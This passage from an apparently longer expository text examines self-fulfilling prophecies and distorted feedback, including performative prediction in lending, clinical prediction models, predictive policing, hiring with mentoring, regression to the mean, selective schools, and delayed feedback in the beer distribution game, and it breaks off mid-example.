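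Combinations of signs predicted outcomes much better. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs in the second week recovered well. With so few patients, a 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a good recovery still runs from 0 to about 21 percent. But Goetze and colleagues point out that in larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or doctors did not practice it, no patient with two of the recommended signs recovered well either.

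The hospitals had withdrawn treatment early from another 39 patients, whom the researchers left out of the main analysis. These patients looked worse on average than those who did poorly despite continued treatment. Of those tested, 48 percent lacked a normal brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7 percent of the treated patients who did poorly and none of those who did well. Most of the 39 would therefore probably have had a poor outcome even with continued treatment. The 33 percent recovery rate does not apply to them, because it comes only from patients who continued treatment, and those patients looked better on average.

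The German results suggest that self-fulfilling prognoses cause avoidable deaths mainly when doctors act early or on a single sign. When doctors wait and combine several signs, withdrawal usually changes how and when a patient dies rather than whether they recover. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction that changes the outcome a transformative prophecy, and one that changes only how the outcome comes about an operative prophecy. Merton's definition covers only transformative prophecies, since it requires the belief to be false at the start. Doctors can't learn from either kind, because the patient's death looks the same in the records in both cases.

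### Retraining until the forecast comes true

Computer models can also help cause the outcomes they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

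Suppose that 10 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast no defaults, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises interest rates enough to add half a point to the default rate. With a forecast of p, the default rate is

q = 0.10 + 0.5p.

The bank starts with a forecast of zero and sees 10 percent default. It retrains its model and forecasts 10 percent, but the higher forecast leads to higher interest rates, and 15 percent default. The next forecast is 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. The gap between the forecast and the default rate halves each time until both settle at 20 percent. The forecast is now perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rate matches the observed rate. But the default rate is twice what it would be if the forecast were zero, and nothing in the bank's latest records shows that the forecast caused half of the defaults.

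Perdomo and colleagues describe such a resting point as performatively stable. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

θ_stable minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_stable).

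A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate model is tested on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ).

The search for a stable model differs from the search for an optimal one only in whether the data stay fixed while we compare models. The bank keeps them fixed when it retrains, because it fits each new model to data that the last one produced. It is therefore searching for a stable model.

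If the loss in the loan example is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the average loss is 0.10 + 0.30p. It is 0.16 at the stable forecast of 20 percent and lowest, at 0.10, when the forecast is zero. The zero forecast is wrong, since 10 percent of borrowers still default, but it makes borrowers more predictable because defaults become rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict.

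The optimal forecast happens to be the best one for borrowers here, but neither stability nor optimality measures whether an outcome is good for anyone. If 40 percent of borrowers would default at a forecast of zero, the stable forecast would be 80 percent and the average loss would be 0.40 − 0.30p. The optimal forecast would then be 100 percent, at which 90 percent of borrowers would default. A bank that cared only about accuracy would choose that forecast and cause more defaults, because doing so would make the outcomes easier to predict.

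Retraining doesn't always converge. In the example it does because a one-point change in the forecast moves the default rate by less than one point. If it moved the rate by 1.2 points, the forecasts would go from 0 to 10, 22 and 36 percent and keep rising until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges quickly if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere) and a small change to the model cannot shift the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and both the loss and the data respond only gradually to changes in the model. The distance between them depends on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. In the loan examples, where half of any change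 in the forecast passes into the default rate, the stable and optimal models are far apart.

More recent theory gives further reason to doubt that accuracy is a sufficient test. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart. It also finds that such predictions often aren't valuable. The bank's forecast of 20 percent would pass any comparison with its current borrowers, including ones far more demanding than calibration.

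### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals that start using a prediction model usually check whether it still predicts well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can pass this check because it harms patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it than slow-growing ones do.

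Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing tumors. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive six months if all receive radiotherapy and 20 if none do.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumors | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
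| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Discrimination is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because 20 more patients with a poor prognosis have died. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1.

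A calibration check would reveal the problem here, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20 percent survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that stays well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for deciding on treatment. Calibration can hold in both periods only if the hospital treats people as it did before or changes treatment only where the change doesn't affect the outcome. A useful model has to change some outcomes, which makes its original predictions less accurate, so a model whose warnings avert harm will look worse after the hospital starts using it.

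If the hospital retrains the model to correct the calibration error, the harm will be harder to see. The new model will predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, the hospital will keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20 percent will survive. The model will then be performatively stable, with good discrimination and perfect calibration.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. There, a hospital can tell whether the model did harm if it knows its own previous policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether AUC rose or fell. For more complicated settings, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a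 trial measures whether patients benefit, whereas the American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed focuses mostly on whether predictions remain accurate.

A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. If a model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they lose access to ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it would no longer be using ECMO to treat them.

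*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the loop but leave less data to learn from. It could also produce a filtered sample, a problem Elmer and colleagues warn about in studies that exclude everyone who died after withdrawal of life support.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

A forecast can also confirm itself by changing what people record, even if the events themselves stay the same. Police find some crimes only where they patrol. If a computer model sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the patrols will record more crime there, and the model will send more patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this loop with a mathematical model based on drawing balls from an urn.

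In a simple version, the urn contains red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each morning the police draw a ball, patrol the neighborhood it stands for and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color. The mix of balls represents both the crime record and the chance of patrolling each neighborhood.

Suppose patrols are equally likely to discover a crime in either neighborhood. The split of patrols will eventually settle, but where it settles depends on early luck, which leaves a permanent difference in the crime record. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, a neighborhood's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it starts with ten of each, there is still a 37 percent chance that one neighborhood ends up with more than 60 percent of the patrols.

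When two areas' crime rates really differ, the feedback loop sends a growing share of patrols to the area with more crime. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 30 percent of its days in A and 20 percent of its days in B. A fair record would attribute 60 percent of crime to A. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color, A's share on a typical path is about 67 percent once the urn holds 120 balls, 75 percent at 360 and 91 percent at 11,000. In the long run almost every patrol goes to A, even though B has two thirds as much crime for patrols to find.

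This is a model, not a measurement of any police force. It assumes that patrols don't prevent crime, whereas Perdomo and colleagues note that sending police to a predicted location may deter crime there, which would lower recorded crime. Residents also report crimes wherever they happen. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the runaway effect but doesn't eliminate it.

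Their remedy is to count fewer of the crimes that police discover in places they visit often. When a patrol discovers a crime in A, the police add a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn. For a crime in B, the probability is A's share. If A has 75 percent of the balls, the police visit it three times as often as B but are a third as likely to count each crime they discover there. The extra patrols and the lower weight cancel out, so new balls arrive in the ratio of 30 to 20 and A's share moves back towards 60 percent. The police can make this correction because they know exactly how likely they were to patrol each neighborhood. Like any reweighting, it would not work for a neighborhood they never visit.

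## Help after selection that hides mistaken choices

An employer that trains and supports everyone it hires can overestimate how well it chooses people, because the help lets some hires succeed who would otherwise have failed.

A *treatment effect* is the change in an outcome caused by how people handle a case after the decision. The waiter's service had such an effect, but how he served people depended on his forecasts. A firm that mentors all its new hires equally isn't acting on a forecast about any one of them, and the mentoring would help just as much if the firm had picked them at random.

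### Two firms with the same record

Two firms each hire 200 people from 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would succeed without help. The first firm uses a valid interview and gives new hires no help, and 160 of them succeed. The second firm uses a worthless interview, so only 100 of its hires would succeed without help, but its mentors rescue 60 of the other 100. Both firms see 80 percent of their hires succeed.

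The mentoring firm's success rate would stay at 80 percent if it hired at random and fall to 50 percent if it stopped mentoring. But a manager who credits the interview for the firm's success will probably keep the interview and cut the mentoring when money is short.

To tell the firms apart, someone has to vary the selection and the help separately. Suppose either firm could offer mentoring that rescues 60 percent of the people who would otherwise fail, and could take on some of the applicants its interviewers rejected. The success rates would be:

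| | Selecting firm | Mentoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the interview, no mentoring | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Chosen by the interview, mentoring | 92 percent | 80 percent |
| Rejected by the interview, no mentoring | 43 percent | 50 percent |
| Rejected by the interview, mentoring | 77 percent | 80 percent |

A fair test of the interview compares chosen and rejected applicants who get the same treatment. Without mentoring, the two groups differ by about 38 points at the selecting firm and not at all at the mentoring firm. The Houston medical school made this kind of comparison when it taught the 50 initially rejected applicants alongside its other students.

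A test of the mentoring compares people selected by interview who have a mentor with those who don't. At the mentoring firm, the gap between these groups is 30 points. If the firm randomly assigned about 40 people to each group, it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Tracing rejected applicants who found similar jobs elsewhere would be cheaper, but it could mislead the mentoring firm. If other employers offered no mentoring, only half of these applicants would succeed, compared with 80 percent of the firm's own hires. The interview would then appear to have selected much better people, even though it is worthless.

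Existing records can offer a clue. If interview ratings and performance follow a normal distribution, they would correlate at about 0.28 among the selecting firm's 200 hires, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.40. At the mentoring firm, the expected correlation is zero. But if mentors spent more time with people who interviewed well, the ratings would predict performance there too, for the same reason that the waiter's forecasts predicted tips.

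### How confidence grows without skill

In a 1978 article, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgments that research has shown to be poor. In their model, outcomes depend on the validity of the judgment, the base rate, the selection ratio and the treatment effect. Confidence then depends on how much experience people have, how often they get positive and negative feedback, and how much each kind of feedback matters to them.

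Two equations express the idea in simplified form. Let h be the hit rate without help, and let t be the share of would-be failures that help turns into successes. The hit rate the firm sees is

H = h + t(1 − h).

For the mentoring firm, this is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose each success raises a manager's confidence by a and each failure lowers it by b. After n hires, the expected change in confidence is

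n[aH − b(1 − H)].

Confidence therefore tends to rise whenever H is greater than b/(a + b). At a hit rate of 80 percent, it rises unless a failure counts more than four times as much as a success. Validity affects confidence only through H, and help weakens that connection. With a base rate of 50 percent and a selection ratio of 20 percent, the visible hit rates are:

| Would-be failures rescued | Validity 0 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 |
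|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 67 percent | 78 percent |
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 77 percent | 85 percent |
| 60 percent | 80 percent | 87 percent | 91 percent |

When new hires get no help, a good interview produces a hit rate 28 points higher than a worthless one. When mentors rescue 60 percent of the hires who would otherwise fail, the difference shrinks to 11 points. In a firm that hires 25 people a year, chance alone typically moves the hit rate by about 8 points from one year to the next, so a manager could improve the interview considerably and see little sign of it.

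The way people remember outcomes may make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by William Estes with simulated opinion polls, in which people remembered how often an event had happened rather than its probability. To turn a count into a probability, a person must also keep track of the times the event didn't happen. A manager at the mentoring firm who remembers only successes would remember 160 after hiring 200 people and 320 after hiring 400, although the hit rate is the same.

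Using a formal model, Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. The result shows that ordinary feedback could be enough to sustain this overconfidence, but it doesn't show how many managers are overconfident.

### When good results teach nothing

Hillel Einhorn called such situations *outcome-irrelevant learning structures*. In these tasks, good outcomes don't correct poor judgment, and may even reinforce it, because the person doesn't understand what produces the outcomes. His chapter *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making* belongs to the same line of work on rules that survive experience. At the mentoring firm, good outcomes do reinforce poor judgment, because as the mentors improve, the interviewers see more successes and have less reason to question their method.

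Even without help after selection, a poor decision rule can seem to work if most of the options are good. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a shopper who buys a product only if it passes all of several tests. If 90 percent of the products on sale are satisfactory and the tests are useless, 90 percent of purchases will still turn out well. It is unclear whether these successes strengthen the shopper's faith in the rule or just the habit of buying particular products. People are often unaware of the rules they apply, which makes the rules harder to question.

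Einhorn and Hogarth compare this to the superstitious behavior that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in pigeons. The pigeons got food at fixed intervals regardless of what they did, and some began to repeat what they had been doing when it arrived. A manager's mistake can be harder to detect than a pigeon's, because the firm's actions do help its employees succeed and the manager is wrong only about which action helps.

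### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Help can also make good judgment look bad. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 departing patients a 40 percent risk of readmission. Nurses then phone these patients, and the calls prevent half of the expected readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so 80 of the warnings look like false alarms. But 20 of those 80 patients would have been readmitted without the calls, and nobody can tell which ones.

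The calls lower the model's AUC, a measure of discrimination, from 0.68 to 0.58. If they prevented three quarters of the flagged patients' readmissions, 10 percent of both flagged and unflagged patients would return, and AUC would fall to 0.50, the same as guessing. A hospital might then scrap the model because the nurses' calls had prevented so many readmissions.

Disaster planners face the same difficulty, which they call the preparedness paradox. When precautions prevent most of the damage, the danger looks exaggerated and the precautions look wasteful. But there would also be little damage if the danger really had been small, so a mild outcome alone can't show that the planners were right.

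*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that a model designed to predict patients' risk without treatment will appear to overestimate that risk if some of the patients used to test it received effective treatment. This happens regardless of how doctors chose whom to treat.

Retraining can turn the apparent error into a real one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that models can become "victims of their own success", because a model retrained on patients who got help will underestimate the risk to similar patients who don't get it. In the hospital example, the retrained model would put the flagged patients' risk at 20 percent. If nurses telephoned only patients above 30 percent, this group would no longer get calls, and 40 of the next 100 would return. Retraining the model again would restore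 the warnings, and the cycle could repeat.

Leaving treated patients out of the test doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often decide whom to help by a fixed rule, such as a readmission score above 10. The test then leaves out everyone above the cutoff, and reweighting the remaining patients can't make up for the missing ones.

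Pausing the calls for everyone would give an unbiased test, but the hospital might have to furlough the nurses or find them other work. A randomized trial avoids this. If the nurses telephoned a random 50 of the 100 flagged patients, about 10 of those 50 would return, compared with 20 of the other 50. The hospital would learn that the warnings were right and that the calls worked, but calls could have prevented about 10 of the readmissions in the second group. Hold-out sets, which keep some patients outside the system as a comparison group, raise the same ethical problem.

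Chen and colleagues also show that carelessly mixing treated and untreated patients can make a hospital choose the wrong model. If two models are equally accurate about untreated risk, the one that gives higher scores to the people who benefit most from help will look worse, because more of its warnings won't come true. They reweight the treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without help. In their tests, this led to better choices between models than using the control group alone.

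### Why asthma looked protective

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example of treatment misleading a model. They were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could prioritize those at highest risk. The data covered 14,199 patients, according to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019). The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and treated those patients so aggressively and effectively that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

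Suppose 15 percent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 6 percent with intensive care, while 10 percent of other patients die with ordinary care. If every asthma patient gets intensive care, the recorded death rates are 6 percent for them and 10 percent for the others. A model that predicts 6 percent for asthma patients is correct as long as they keep getting intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because 6 percent looks safe, at least 15 percent may die.

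Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana and colleagues could see it because they used a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature, such as age or asthma, and from some pairs of features. A doctor can inspect the contribution for asthma and recognize that it makes no medical sense.

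There are several ways to correct such a model, but each needs knowledge from outside the records. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes editing the model directly and calls its change to the asthma term conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining would probably show that asthma itself increases the risk. But if that feature recorded intensive care and every asthma patient had received it, the result would depend on the assumption that the care helps them as much as it helps other patients.

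Treatment can also look harmful when doctors give it to people already at high risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a paper from 2026, notes that prediction models commonly estimate that blood-pressure drugs raise risk when they actually lower it. A likely reason is that people who need these drugs have a higher risk to begin with. Forcing a model to use the drugs' true effect can make its predictions less accurate. The paper proposes using one component to predict a patient's risk under current treatment and another to estimate how that risk would change if the treatment changed.

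The choice of outcome can also mislead. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* considers Covid-19 models that predict whether a patient will die or enter intensive care. Such a model assigns high risk both to patients close to death and to patients whom doctors tend to prioritize for intensive care. Doctors who used it to allocate beds would partly be following their own past priorities.

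### Improvement that would have happened anyway

In the cases so far, people overlooked a real treatment effect or misread its direction. They can also see an effect where none exists, because unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens whenever luck affects results.

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes flight school instructors who praised every well-executed maneuver, as psychologists had advised. The instructors came to believe that praise made pilots worse, because pilots praised for a complex maneuver usually did less well on the next attempt. But an exceptionally good attempt is usually due partly to luck, so the next one would probably have been worse whatever the instructors said.

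If scores on two attempts have the same average and spread and correlate at r, a pilot who scores z standard deviations above average on the first attempt can expect to score rz standard deviations above average on the second. Suppose r is 0.4 and scores are normally distributed. A pilot who scores 1.5 standard deviations above average can expect to score 0.6 above average on the next attempt, and will do worse than before 84 percent of the time. A pilot who scores 1.5 below average will do better 84 percent of the time. An instructor who praises the good attempt and criticizes the bad one will see what looks like strong evidence that criticism works, even if neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

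Criticism could appear to help even if it did harm. If it lowered the next score by 0.2 standard deviations, 78 percent of criticized pilots would still improve. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people are therefore "most often rewarded for punishing others, and punished for rewarding".

Training in statistics didn't prevent this mistake. Kahneman and Tversky asked psychology graduate students about the instructors, and none suggested regression as the cause. In another question, the students were asked for a range for the true IQ of a randomly selected person who had scored 140 on an imperfect test. The range should have been centered below 140, closer to the average, because a score that high probably includes some good luck. Of 108 students, 73 gave a range centered on 140 and 11 gave one centered above it.

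New hires tend to perform less well than their interviews suggested, because of regression to the mean. If a firm hires the top fifth of candidates on an interview with a validity of 0.3, their interview ratings will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, but their performance only about 0.42 above it. A manager who expected outstanding employees may blame the training program. If the firm then sends its worst performers on a course, they will probably improve, and the manager may credit the course. To find out whether it helped, the firm would need to compare them with equally poor performers who didn't take it.

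### Cutoffs at elite schools

Selective schools can make the opposite mistake from the mentoring firm by crediting their teaching for results that come from choosing strong students. In *The Elite Illusion* (2014), Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak separated the effects of teaching and selection at public schools in Boston and New York that admit students by competitive exam.

Students at these schools do much better than others on standardized tests, but they already did before they enrolled. An earlier version of the study reports that, even at one of the least competitive schools in each city, applicants who received an offer had already scored 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who did not. Seventh graders at Boston's most competitive school had started more than 1.5 standard deviations ahead of students in regular public schools.

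Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing applicants who barely cleared the admissions cutoff with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be almost identical in ability, so a jump in later results at the cutoff would be evidence that the offer of a place made a difference.

Some students who miss a cutoff get in later, and some who clear it go elsewhere, so researchers estimate the effect of attending by dividing the jump in later scores at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. Suppose 80 percent of students just above the cutoff attend and 20 percent of those just below it do. If scores jump by 0.03 standard deviations, the estimated effect of attending is 0.03/0.6, or 0.05 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that an offer affects scores only by changing whether students attend.

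Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. The exceptions included a modest gain in high school English for minority applicants in Boston and higher SAT scores for a small group of ninth-grade applicants. Estimates were broadly similar for applicants in the top half and top quarter on earlier tests, so the schools did not appear to help stronger students more than those who barely got in.

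Applicants who narrowly missed the most selective schools often went to above-average schools, so these results measure the benefit of an elite school over a good one. They don't show that the elite schools taught their students nothing. The elite schools also had larger classes, which could have offset some of the benefit of stronger classmates and harder courses. Boston Latin had 22 students per teacher, compared with 15 in the district's high schools. The study measured academic results, not friendships or later careers.

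A graph of success rates on both sides of the hiring cutoff would also distinguish the two firms, if each ranked its applicants by interview score and could track the ones it rejected. At the selecting firm, the success rate would rise steadily with interview score, reaching about 70 percent at the cutoff with no jump there. At the mentoring firm, the rate would be 50 percent at every score below the cutoff and 80 percent at every score above it. Researchers can draw this graph for schools because admitted and rejected students take the same state tests, but employers rarely have an equivalent measure for people who work elsewhere.

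### Lotteries and waiting lists

A school with more suitable applicants than places can choose among them by lottery. Winners and losers are then alike on average across the whole range of applicants, not just near a cutoff. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite lottery studies that found no gains in test scores from selective middle schools in China or from higher-scoring high schools in Chicago.

Other studies have found substantial effects. Joshua Angrist, Parag Pathak and colleagues used admission lotteries to study KIPP Lynn, a charter school in Massachusetts. In 2012, they reported gains of about 0.36 standard deviations in math and 0.12 in reading for each year a student spent there. Two of these researchers also found almost no benefit from elite schools, which, unlike KIPP Lynn, select their students by examination.

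Studies of selective schools have also had mixed results. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite research that found higher scores on a national examination in Romania and large gains in Trinidad and Tobago, but at most modest gains in Britain. The effect depends on what the school offers and where its rejected applicants go instead, so a school in Trinidad can't use a result from Boston to judge whether its own teaching works.

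Admission can also affect earnings without changing test scores. Mark Hoekstra compared applicants on either side of the admissions cutoff at an American state's flagship university and reported in 2009 that attending raised white men's earnings by about 20 percent. In the Netherlands, where medical schools used lotteries to allocate places, Nadine Ketel and colleagues found in 2016 that in every year after graduation, doctors earned at least 20 percent more than they would have in their next-best occupation. After 22 years, the difference was almost 50 percent. Part of that premium may come from limits on how many people may practice medicine rather than from what medical schools teach.

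Waiting lists can serve as lotteries if the order is random, but comparing people who received offers with those who didn't introduces a bias. Suppose a school has one place and works down a random list until someone accepts. The last person to get an offer always accepts it, whereas the people further down are an ordinary mix of those who would accept and those who would decline. If applicants who would accept also tend to study harder, the group with offers may do better even if the school has no effect. Clément de Chaisemartin and Luc Behaghel showed in 2020 how to remove this bias by giving less weight to people who accepted their offers.

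## Feedback that arrives late

A school that admits students by lottery can fairly measure its effect on them, but it may admit several more classes before the results come in. Unlike the outcomes of rejected candidates, late outcomes eventually reach learners, but the delay can still mislead them in three ways. So much may have happened since the decision that the learner can't tell what caused the outcome. The learner may have to act again before seeing the outcome, and may repeat a mistake or correct it twice. Or the learner may rely on an early substitute, such as a first-year review, that ranks the options differently from the final result.

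### Two types of hire

Suppose a firm hires 100 people of type A and 100 of type B. Of the type A hires, 20 fail in their first year and none fail later. Of the type B hires, 5 fail in their first year, none fail in their second and 40 fail in their third.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Still successful after one year | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Still successful after three years | 80 percent | 55 percent |

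A one-year review favors B by 15 points, while a three-year review favors A by 25.

Now suppose that each year the firm hires 200 people and reviews its hiring. After the first review it hires only type B. From then on, the manager keeps hiring the same type if total failures fell that year and switches if they rose.

| Year | Hired | First-year failures | Third-year failures | Total | Manager's response |
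|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 A, 100 B | 25 | 0 | 25 | Hire B |
| 2 | 200 B | 10 | 0 | 10 | Keep B |
| 3 | 200 B | 10 | 40 | 50 | Switch to A |
| 4 | 200 A | 40 | 80 | 120 | Switch to B |
| 5 | 200 B | 10 | 80 | 90 | Keep B |
| 6 | 200 B | 10 | 0 | 10 | Keep B |
| 7 | 200 B | 10 | 80 | 90 | Switch to A |
| 8 | 200 A | 40 | 80 | 120 | Switch to B |

The switch to A in year 4 is correct, but failures more than double that year because 80 people hired in year 2 fail. The manager blames the new hires and goes back to B. The pattern of years 5 to 8 then repeats indefinitely, and the firm hires the worse type three years in four. It averages 77.5 failures a year, compared with 40 if it always hired type A.

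More experience would make the manager more confident in the wrong answer. In the repeating cycle, the firm averages 120 failures in years when it hires type A and 63 in years when it hires type B. The best year, with 10 failures, comes two years after the firm hired type A, but by then it is hiring type B again, so the manager credits type B.

### Delays of a few seconds

Psychologists can separate the effect of late feedback from the effect of a slow pace. In *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning*, Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026) had students in California sort striped discs into two categories. The students knew which feature mattered (thick bars in one category and thin bars in the other, for example), so they only had to learn where the cutoff lay. One group got feedback 3.5 seconds after each answer. Another got it after half a second, then waited 3.5 seconds for the next disc.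 A control group waited half a second for the feedback and another half a second for the next disc.

Students with delayed feedback needed about one standard deviation more trials than either of the other groups to reach nine correct answers out of ten. The longer gap between trials made no significant difference. However, the researchers excluded more than a quarter of the students as outliers who probably weren't engaged with the task, and the difference between the groups disappears if those students are included.

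In a second experiment, 34 students in Australia had to discover which of six features mattered, but didn't have to learn a cutoff. Delaying feedback had no significant effect, though the groups were small and the difference in how many problems they solved came close to significance (p = 0.06). Crossley and colleagues review earlier studies that provide stronger evidence. Delays of up to 10 seconds generally do little harm when people can state the rule in words, but delays as short as 2.5 seconds impair learning when people must combine features in a way they can't describe.

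The usual explanation is that people can hold a verbal rule in working memory until feedback arrives. Learning without words seems to depend on strengthening recently active connections in the brain, and the trace of that activity fades within seconds. Crossley and colleagues simulated several accounts of how people learn a cutoff. In one, an error on an item with value x changes the cutoff c by

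(α/t)(x − c),

where α is the learning rate and t is the delay. Raising the delay from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds makes each correction a seventh as large. A cutoff that merely drifted in memory would have suffered most from the long gap between trials, which is not what the students' results showed.

Employers also have to learn a cutoff for hiring. The right cutoff depends partly on how common each category is (the base rate), and in a 2015 experiment Bohil and Wismer found that people adjusted less to base rates when feedback came late. A hiring manager waits years for feedback, rather than seconds as in the experiment. The original impression is unlikely to last that long, so the manager has to rely on memory or written records to connect an outcome with the judgment behind it.

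### Ordering again before the first order arrives

The beer distribution game, a classroom simulation developed at MIT, shows what can happen when people act again before their last action has taken effect. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analyzed 11 games with 44 players in total.

In each game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week they fill the orders they receive and place an order with the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Consumers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5, but only the retailer sees this, and the players may not confer.

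| | Average cost | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 |

The benchmark is the cost of following a simple ordering rule with the best settings. Sterman found those settings by simulating this game, so they suit a pattern of demand that the players didn't know in advance. The tenfold difference therefore overstates how much the players could have saved. But their orders swung far more than demand did. Consumers' weekly orders rose by 4 cases, while the factory's rose by an average of 28 at their peak.

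Sterman explained the swings by fitting a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βL).

S is the player's stock minus any unfilled orders, L is the beer already ordered but not yet received, and S′ is the target. The player orders a share α of the shortfall each week, and β is the share of L that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but players averaged 0.34. Sterman compares ignoring L to still being hungry and ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes.

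Suppose a factory is 30 cases short, has nothing on order, and orders enough extra beer each week to cover 65% of the shortfall (α = 0.65). A manager who counts the beer already on order will order about 20, 7 and 2 extra cases over three weeks, or 29 in all, while one who ignores it will order about 20 each week, or 59 in all. One factory manager in the study ordered roughly like the second. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases.

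Players also learned the wrong lesson. When Sterman asked them to sketch consumer demand after the game, most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and they blamed these imaginary swings for their results. Many thought better forecasts would have helped. But a player who forgets about orders already on the way would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

### Misjudging how long effects take

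Players of the beer game could see their past orders, but in many jobs nobody knows which past action produced today's result. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* reports simulations in which the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the delay. If a firm chooses between two recruitment methods each year, it has 8 possible histories to compare when its performance depends on the last three choices, and 1,024 when it depends on the last ten.

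Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, tested how simulated learners cope with delays they don't recognize. Their running example is a plant manager who divides 100 units of staff time among three activities, such as process improvement, maintenance and production. If the amounts are a, b and c, output is

a^(1/2) × b^(1/3) × c^(1/6).

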